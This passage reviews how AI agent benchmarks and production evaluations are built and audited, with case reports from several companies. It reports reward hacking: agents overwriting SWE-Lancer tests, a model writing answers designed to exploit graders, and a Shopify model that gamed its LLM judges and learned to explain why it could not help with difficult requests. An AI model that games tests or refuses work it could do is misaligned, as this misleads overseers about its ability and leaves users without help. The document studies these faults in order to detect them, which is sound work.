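Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, looked for errors that make agents' scores too high or too low. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers whether only an agent with the tested skill can solve the task, whether the grader passes only runs that complete the task, and whether the developers report the benchmark's weaknesses. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, seven had faults in their tasks, seven had faults in their grading, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The table also includes CVE-Bench, a security benchmark that the researchers repaired.

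| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | The grader passes an unchanged database when the agent should refuse a request | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the tests | An agent that does so scores 100% |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | Scores about 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench | The grader looks for a SLEEP command in a log without checking that the attack worked | Scores 32.5 points too high |
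| WebArena | Text matching ignores irrelevant additions, and an LLM judge accepts some empty replies | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | Score 28 points too low |

The first two rows show worst cases, in which an agent exploits the fault. The score of an agent that doesn't exploit it could be much more accurate. Still, an agent that did nothing in τ-bench outscored one based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

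### Tests of the grader itself

These audits suggest a set of tests that a team can run on its own graders before it trusts a score.

| Test | A fault it detects | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution must pass | A task that is impossible on the test machine | Tests that accept only the reference solution |
| A second solution, written from the instructions alone, must pass | A required function name that the instructions omit | Rejection of a third valid approach |
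| An agent that does nothing must fail | An unchanged database that counts as success | A wrong action that counts as success |
| Deliberately damaged answers must fail | A grader that looks only for a keyword | Kinds of damage that nobody tried |
| People read a sample of transcripts | Invented claims and rejected correct work | Rare faults |

Running the reference solution is quick, but it shows only that the reference and the grader agree. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one task told agents to analyse a file recorded at 1,000 hertz, but the reference solution read a different one, recorded at 100 hertz. The reference could have passed every time without following the instructions. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) therefore adds a second test, in which someone solves each case exactly as the instructions describe and records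 how close the result comes. The project found 28 faults in its graders, 24 of which caused correct work to fail.

The test with an inactive agent needs care when the right response is to refuse, because a refund agent that correctly refuses also leaves the database unchanged. To distinguish the two agents, the grader can also check for a message telling the customer the reason for the refusal.

Deliberately damaged answers are most useful for testing a grader when they are nearly right. *Back to Basics* (2026) made three test cases from each valid recording of a web task. The complete recording had to pass, while a copy cut just before the last required step and an empty run had to fail. Teams testing an LLM judge should also compare its verdicts on the damaged copies with its verdicts on the originals, as Mohammadi did, because a judge that flags everything would catch every damaged copy.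 One 8-billion-parameter judge in his study flagged 397 of 400 runs.

Software can help find faults in graders. In *Veritas* (2026), a language model read the code of official graders and wrote answers designed to exploit them. The researchers counted a fault only if such an answer fooled the real grader. In one biology task, the score did not fall when an agent added wrong genes to its list. The researchers also tested the auditing model on a correct grader and on one with a planted fault. Tu and colleagues had language models compare each task's instructions, reference solution, grader and environment. They found 12 faults in a benchmark of 102 scientific tasks that nine subject experts had already helped to review, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all 12. Auditing 50 tasks with five models costs under $15, but experts still have to check which of the reported faults are real.

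Of these tests, only reading transcripts uses the agent's own behaviour, which can differ greatly from planted faults. When Mohammadi let a model drive the agent, the step-by-step judge flagged only 6 of 13 faulty runs, although it had flagged 44 of 50 planted cases in which the agent stopped too early. The faulty runs it missed ended with a reply that sounded like a solution, and none of the planted cases ended that way.

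People can read only a small share of the transcripts, so they may miss rare errors. If 2% of a grader's passes are wrong, a random sample of 50 passes contains no error 36% of the time. A team would need to read about 150 to have a 95% chance of finding one. *Back to Basics* concentrated on runs where its judge and its rule-based checks disagreed. This finds more errors per transcript, but a team also needs to sample runs where the two agree, because both can be wrong.

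### Faults that could survive every test

If the experts misunderstand the company's refund policy, they will write the wrong reference solution, choose damaged answers that fit their mistake, and approve the wrong transcripts. The test results would all be consistent with each other, so they wouldn't reveal the mistake. Someone who didn't help write the gold set is more likely to notice it, especially if they start from the policy itself.

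Missing evidence is just as hard to detect. For *MM-ToolSandBox*, three experts labelled 100 runs from the same information the judge had, including a record of database changes. This is the fairest way to compare the judge's reasoning with the experts'. But if an agent had also sent an email that the system didn't record, neither the experts nor the judge could have detected it. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking parts of the environment that the task shouldn't affect, which would reveal some of these side effects.

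An agent can also get the right result for the wrong reason. When GPT-5.2 solved one of the nearly impossible coding tasks, its reasoning included a parameter memorized from a later release of the software. Without that detail, a reader would have seen only a correct solution. New, unpublished tasks protect against this better than closer reading of agent runs.

Transcripts can't reveal a shortcut that no agent has used yet. SWE-Lancer's grader could have accepted the reference solution and rejected both damaged code and the result of an inactive agent, even though agents could overwrite its tests. To find such a fault, a team has to instruct an agent or a person to get a passing score without doing the task.

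Other faults appear only after the audit, as happened when the websites used in OSWorld's browser tasks changed. Running reference solutions and agents that do nothing takes few resources, so a team can repeat both tests before every comparison of two versions.

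## Case reports from deployed agents

Outsiders could audit the benchmarks in the last section because the developers had published their tasks and graders. Companies rarely publish the tests they use for agents that serve their own staff or customers. Evidence about those tests comes mainly from surveys, conference talks and engineering blogs, and the people describing a system usually built it.

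### How companies test their agents

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use and analysed 86 survey responses about such agents. Of the 31 respondents who answered the question about evaluation methods, 74% used human checks, 52% an LLM judge and 42% fixed rules. With so few answers, the 95% interval for the share using a judge runs from 35% to 68%. The abstract says that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents could choose several methods, so the answers don't show which one they relied on most.

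Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of test cases with expected outputs. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different groups of users get different versions. Some teams in regulated fields needed months to collect and label data, and others built a different product for each client. Every interviewed team that used an LLM judge also had people review outputs. Two of these teams sent answers to experts when the judge's confidence was low, and checked a random sample of the rest.

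Many participants came from the researchers' professional networks, and data collection ended in November 2025. Pan and colleagues therefore advise against treating the percentages as estimates for the whole industry.

### Stripe's threat-modelling agent

The payments company Stripe built a gold set for one security agent and largely did without one for another. Stripe engineers Jeffrey Zhang and Siddh Shah described both agents in a March 2026 talk. Handelman, in *[un]prompted 2026*, links to a recording, and ai-era's *Guardrails Beyond Vibes* summarises the transcript and slides in detail.

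Stripe's threat-modelling agent reads a request for a security review and lists the risks in the planned change, with ways to reduce them. Stripe built it because requests were arriving faster than its security engineers could handle them. Fixed rules that compared risk categories and searched for keywords could not grade the agent's reports properly. The categories came from a framework published by MITRE, a US research organisation, and the agent could find the right risk in two runs but file it under a different category in each. A correct risk with the wrong category counted as a failure. For example, a warning that outsiders could send false payment updates might go under forged messages in one run and missing authentication in the other.

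The team replaced the rules with reference-based grading. People wrote the expected threat models from past security reviews, and an LLM judge decided whether the agent's report conveyed the same risks. The speakers asked why the team should trust a language model to grade threat models if it doesn't trust one to write them. They answered that people decide which risks belong in the report, while the judge only compares meanings. That makes the judge's task easier, but the summary includes no figure for how often the judge and the engineers agreed.

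The team used the gold set to measure three changes:

- **A line in the prompt.** After studying low-scoring cases, the team told the agent to always consider authorisation and single sign-on. Accuracy rose by 10%.
- **A new base model.** The team compared models on an enlarged set containing several copies of each case, to average out random variation. Switching to the best model raised accuracy by 10%.
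- **JSON formatting.** Instructions to return the report in JSON, a structured data format, looked harmless in individual runs but lowered accuracy by 10%. conference-intel's *Guardrails beyond Vibes*, another summary of the talk, also reports this drop.

It is unclear from either summary whether these are percentage points or relative changes. At 80% accuracy, a relative change of 10% is 8 points. The summaries also lack a definition of accuracy. If it means recall alone, the new line in the prompt may have raised it simply by making the agent list more risks.

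The JSON result may mean that the agent found fewer risks, or that the judge was worse at matching JSON to prose. In the running example, where 80% of answers are correct, a fall in the judge's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.775 would lower the pass rate by 10 points even if the agent performed just as well. Experts could tell the two explanations apart by checking the cases whose verdict changed. The team had good reason to hold back the change in either case, but the agent had become worse only if it found fewer risks.

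### Why about 80% was enough

Stripe set an initial accuracy target of about 80% because a security engineer would review each threat model, confirm the relevant threats and reject the others. The speakers thought an agent sending its reports straight to engineering teams would need to be much more accurate. The team began with one narrow category of reviews and ran the agent in shadow mode, hiding its output from users until the test scores were acceptable.

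Human review probably corrects irrelevant threats better than missing ones, because an engineer can reject an irrelevant threat by reading it but has to think of a missing one independently. An agent that finds 80% of the real threats may therefore need more checking than one that finds them all and adds some irrelevant ones, even if both have the same overall score.

The agent runs its sub-agents in a fixed order. One group collects documents and discussions about the request, several security specialists then work in parallel, and a last group writes the report. The team had tried letting a coordinating agent choose the specialists, but it didn't reliably call the relevant ones. Each specialist has a list of questions it must cover, such as how sensitive the data is.

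Some requests were too vague to review. For a ticket that asked only for more reliable message delivery, an early version of the agent invented details about encryption. The team then changed the agent to report when information was missing. A gold set made from completed reviews could easily miss this problem, because the engineer has usually obtained the missing details by the end of a review.

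### The routing agent and its tools

Stripe's other agent tells developers which security team to contact. The team that built it decided that the questions were too varied for a fixed gold set, so it relied on feedback from a growing group of users. The agent started on an internal web page for the team, moved to Slack, and then became available to all developers through Stripe's internal chat interface.

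The first version of the agent answered in one step without tools and made mistakes about Stripe's internal terms. The second had many tools and was accurate, but took about ten minutes to answer. To speed it up, the team removed the tools one at a time and retested the agent on questions with known answers. The final version had two tools and answered in about 30 seconds.

The routing agent had a small test set, although user feedback was the main evidence. The summary doesn't give the number of questions. If there were 20, one changed answer would move the score by five points, so random variation could make a useful tool look unnecessary. Removing one tool at a time also can't show whether a tool discarded early would have become useful after another was removed.

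Other teams have built gold sets for routing. Microsoft's *Hierarchical Waterfall Evaluation of Query Classification, Retrieval & Generation* (2025) describes a system for a large client. Experts labeled each question with the agent or agents that should handle it. Developers compared the router's choices with these labels and focused on the most damaging errors. Accuracy rose from the 70% range to the high 80s.

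Microsoft then tested document retrieval and answers only on correctly routed questions. This helps a team locate an error, but it makes the retrieval and answer scores harder to compare between versions. If the router starts to route more of the difficult questions correctly, those questions enter the retrieval test and can lower its score even though retrieval hasn't changed.

### OpenAI's data agent

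OpenAI's internal data agent answers employees' questions by writing database queries. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026) report in *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent* that the company's data platform has more than 3,500 users and 70,000 datasets, many of which are similar enough for people to confuse.

The gold set consists of questions about important metrics and common types of analysis. Each comes with a "golden" query written by hand. The test works like this:

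1. The system sends the question to the part of the agent that generates queries.
2. It runs the query that the agent has written.
3. It compares both the query and the resulting table with the golden query and its result.
4. A grader receives these comparisons and returns a score with an explanation.

OpenAI's grader can accept a differently written query or a table with harmless extra columns. The method resembles Merkle's BADGER, except that the grader, rather than fixed code, gives the final score.

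OpenAI runs these tests continuously during development and also uses them in production to catch regressions early. The agent can change without a new release because it saves users' corrections and applies them to later questions. A wrong correction saved to the shared memory could affect many people's answers, so testing only before each release wouldn't be enough.

A golden query can become outdated too. In one of the post's examples, a logging fault in November 2025 made it look as if fewer people were using a product feature, and a new data source eventually replaced the old one. An evaluation whose golden query still used the old source would have marked the correct answer wrong.

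The test as described covers query generation, but the agent also asks clarifying questions, interprets results and writes reports. Xu and colleagues explain how OpenAI tests the agent but publish no accuracy figures for the agent or its grader.

OpenAI's engineers, unlike Stripe's, found that very detailed instructions often led the agent to take wrong steps and that general guidance worked better. The tasks may explain the difference, since every threat model has to cover certain topics while data questions vary widely. Neither company published a measured comparison of the two approaches.

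### Companies that checked their judges

Meta had used a group of LLM judges for over a year before it tested the whole system against independently reviewed labels. The judges assess agents that answer customers on behalf of businesses. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) reports that the system's Youden's J for detecting the agent's own failures was −0.022, no better than chance. Each part had looked acceptable on its own, and human reviewers working alongside the judges had compensated for the judges' errors.

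Because J was so close to zero, a real 10-point rise in failures would have lowered the reported failure rate by about 0.2 points. Over several audits, Meta revised its guidelines and judges and retrained its reviewers.

| Audit | J for the agent's own failures | J for missing business information |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| First follow-up | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Second follow-up | 0.33 | 0.52 |
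| Final | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Human comparison, final audit | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Because Meta made these changes together, the audits can't show which helped. In a separate record of one agent in one language region, the judges and reviewers both improved for four and a half months and then levelled off. Luo and Gao also note that they have no confidence intervals for the differences between judges and people.

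Shopify built an LLM judge for its assistant, Sidekick. *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems* reports that at least three product experts labelled each conversation. Repeated changes to the judge's prompt raised its agreement with people from a κ of 0.02 to 0.61, compared with 0.69 between people. The post doesn't specify whether the final figure comes from conversations that weren't used to revise the prompt.

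Shopify then used its judges to train a model, which learned to exploit them. For example, when a merchant asked for customers whose accounts were enabled, the model searched customer tags for the word "enabled" instead of checking the account status. It also learned to explain why it couldn't help with difficult requests. After the team updated the judges, their average correlation with human judgments rose from 0.66 to 0.75. Agreement measured before training doesn't cover mistakes the model learns during training, so a team needs to measure it again afterwards.

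The bank Nubank has published the most detail about its labels. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes judges for an agent that handles questions about card deliveries. Three operations analysts labelled each example and explained their decisions. The majority verdict became the label. Software called GEPA then used a language model to rewrite the judge's prompt based on the judge's errors and the analysts' explanations. The team measured accuracy on the 30% of labels it had held back.

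| What the judge checks | Labels in total | Always giving the commonest verdict | Handwritten prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in reissuing a card | 888 | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Verification of customer input | 90 | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Use of delivery data | 816 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Conciseness | 246 | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

The judge's 88.9% accuracy was published with a 95% interval of ±0.00. That interval covers only the variation between five runs on the same examples, which all gave the same accuracy. The judge got 24 of the about 27 held-out examples in that set right. An interval that accounts for the choice of examples runs from about 72% to 96%, which includes the 77.8% that a judge could reach by always giving the same verdict.

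Optimisation also increased agreement between judge models. On card reissues, GPT-5 and o3 agreed with each other at a κ of 0.95, but the optimised GPT-4.1-mini judge matched the analysts on only 82% of those examples, a κ of about 0.64.

Stripe had less success with automatic optimisation. It tried to improve its prompts with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to improve programs. The variations it produced were mostly paraphrases, and testing them cost too much. Nubank's software had the analysts' reasons to work from, which may have helped it make more useful changes.

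### Do better test scores mean happier customers?

Nubank also compared its judges' scores with customers' reactions. It tested ten new versions of the card-delivery agent against the original and measured, straight after a conversation, how likely customers were to recommend the service. Versions with fewer failures in the offline tests received better ratings. The two most improved versions had failure rates 20 to 25 percentage points lower than the original, and the rating rose by up to 37 points. The share of customers who solved their problem without a human rose by 29 percentage points.

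This is better evidence than an offline score alone, but it doesn't show that the judges caused the improvement or could predict its size. The original agent could only search help pages and transfer customers to a person. Later versions could look up deliveries and reissue cards, which would improve both the judges' scores and the customers' ratings. The team also used the judges to discard unpromising versions, so it never learned how customers would have rated those.

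The relationship between failure rate and customer rating varied greatly among Nubank's other agents. The debt-management agent's failure rate fell by 3.5 points, and its customer rating rose by 40. For the credit-limit agent, two failure rates fell by 15 and 11 points, while the rating rose by 4.5. The agents had different judges and started from different levels, so a team can't use one agent's results to predict how much a change in another will affect its customer rating.

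Gupta and colleagues point out that a company can raise the AI's customer ratings just by transferring difficult cases or frustrated customers to people. The human agents' ratings would then look worse by comparison, because they would receive the harder cases.

### What the reports leave out

A single example can show that a grading method fails. If a report names the right risk and the grader rejects it because of its label, the method has failed regardless of the size of the gold set. A claim that accuracy rose by 10% needs much more support, which most of these reports don't provide.

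| Company | Size of test or label set | Judge's agreement with people | Repetitions | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe, threat models | Not given | Not given | Several copies per case, number not given | None |
| OpenAI | Not given | Not given | Not given | None |
| Microsoft's client, routing | Not given | No judge needed | Not given | None |
| Meta | Not given | J of 0.55 and 0.69 | Four audits | None |
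| Shopify | Not given | κ of 0.61 | Not given | None |
| Nubank | 90 to 888 labels per judge | 73% to 89% accuracy | Five per judge | For judge accuracy and failure rates, not for customer ratings |
| Vercel | 5 queries | Not given | Apparently one per query | None |

Companies also choose which projects to write about. A team whose new judge made no difference has little reason to report it, so reported gains are probably larger than typical ones.

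Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* shows why the size of the test set matters. The software company replaced most of its internal data agent's specialised tools with direct access to files, and reports that the success rate rose from 80% (four of five queries) to 100%. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time would answer all five queries correctly in 33% of tests, so this result is weak evidence that accuracy improved.

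The new agent was also 3.5 times as fast, and faster on every query. The old agent's published average of about 12 steps per query implies a total of about 60, but its failed query alone took 100. The average must either leave out that query or come from different runs.

A small test set can still help select outputs for human review. Retolaza Ardanaz (2026), in *Scalable Oversight*, tested a pipeline on 45 call summaries from the Dutch telecoms company KPN, with labels reviewed by people. The resulting check was better at selecting summaries for human review than at passing or failing them automatically. The automatic metrics that best matched the labels were different on a public set of 100 cases.

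### Would a 10-point change stand out?

The answer for Stripe depends on the size of its gold set and the number of runs. The table gives the 95% margin around a measured difference between two versions, calculated with the paired-comparison formula from the section on repeated runs. The calculation assumes that the agent is right 80% of the time, that half of the variance in results comes from differences between cases, that the effect of the change has a standard deviation of 10 points across cases, and that the judge makes no errors.

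| Cases in the gold set | One run per case | Five runs per case |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±18 points | ±9 points |
| 50 | ±11 points | ±6 points |
| 100 | ±8 points | ±4 points |
| 200 | ±6 points | ±3 points |

Under these assumptions, a measured change of 10 points would be distinguishable from noise with 100 cases run once each, but not with 50. A team that wants an 80% chance of detecting a real 10-point change would need about 130 cases run once each, or about 33 run five times each. Stripe's copies of each case work like extra runs, so they would have helped considerably in comparing models.

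Choosing the best of several models adds another source of error. If the team runs five equally good models once each on 50 cases, random variation between runs alone would make the winner look almost 5 points better than the average. The team could rerun the winner and the old model and estimate the gain from the new results alone.

The prompt change has a similar problem if the team measured the gain on the same low-scoring cases that led to the change. Authorisation matters in many security reviews, so this instruction is likely to help on new cases too, though perhaps by less than 10%.

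The margins in the table also don't account for the judge's errors, which can make a real change look smaller or different than it is, no matter how many cases the team uses.

### How feedback from production corrects a gold set

Shopify tests its agent on a sample of real conversations instead of relying on cases its staff write, because experts can't anticipate everything users will ask. The sample matches the agent's actual work more closely, as long as it is random and the team updates it when customers' requests change.

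Feedback can also reveal information that the agent lacks. Ramp's *How To Build Agents Users Can Trust* describes an agent that decides whether employees' expenses follow company policy. ZenML's *Agentic Workflow Automation for Financial Operations* (2026), which summarizes a later Ramp talk, reports that live use showed the agent needed employees' job titles. A first-class flight may be allowed for an executive but not for other staff.

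Ramp's offline tests started with five examples that the agent had to get right. The team added more over time, partly from errors that users had flagged. People from several departments also met weekly to label expenses together, which gave them a shared standard, although many of them worked in product, engineering or design rather than finance.

Datadog, a software-monitoring company, has an agent that investigates faults in live systems. The evidence soon expires, so each test case stores the true cause of a fault and a snapshot of the surrounding data. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Bits AI SRE evaluation platform* (2026), using customer feedback to create labels increased the number of labels roughly tenfold. Datadog also adds unrelated components to the snapshots because, without them, the agent scores better in tests than in real investigations.

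According to the same summary, the agent helps validate its own labels. This saves work, but if the agent and a customer make the same mistake about a cause, the wrong label could enter the gold set. A person who hasn't seen the agent's answer should check at least a sample of the labels.

### How the same feedback can mislead

Ramp found that finance teams often approved reasonable expenses that broke the rules. ZenML adds that some users didn't know the policy, trusted their employees without checking, or made careless decisions at weekends. Treating these decisions as correct would have made the agent too lenient.

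Suppose that 20 of 100 expenses break the policy and managers approve 15 of those 20. An agent that applies the policy perfectly would agree with the managers on 85 expenses, while one that approves everything would agree on 95. If Ramp had used the managers' decisions as its gold set, it would have chosen the worse agent. Instead, its own team reviewed the test cases and decided the correct answers from the information available in the system.

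Automation can also remove the feedback it depends on. Ramp's agent now fully handles more than 65% of the company's own expense approvals. No manager decides these cases, so a wrong approval may go unnoticed unless someone checks a sample.

Stripe planned to let users approve or reject each threat its agent reported, and to use their clicks as feedback. This would measure precision but not recall, because users can't click on a threat the agent missed. An agent that reported only the most obvious threat could receive perfect feedback.

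Users who give feedback may not be typical, and Luo and Gao cite evidence that a small group can supply much of it. Users also report failures more readily than routine successes, so a gold set that grows from complaints becomes harder over time. If an agent passes 80 of 100 cases and the team adds 25 failures reported by users, the score falls to 64% even though the agent hasn't changed. The team can avoid this by using a random sample to estimate accuracy and a separate set of past failures to catch regressions.

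In Meta's procedure, a reviewer first labels the conversation without seeing the judge's verdict. If the label and the verdict differ, a more experienced reviewer sees both, along with the judge's reasoning, and makes the final decision. Senior annotators audit a sample of these decisions. Depending on what they find, the team corrects the label, rewrites the guidelines or changes the judge. If a reference answer changes, the team also needs to regrade the stored outputs of earlier versions.

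Late in the audit, even this procedure no longer showed a difference on any measure between the labels from Meta's human reviewers and the reference labels. Luo and Gao concluded that the reviewers' accuracy had become impossible to measure, and warned against reading the result as perfect performance.
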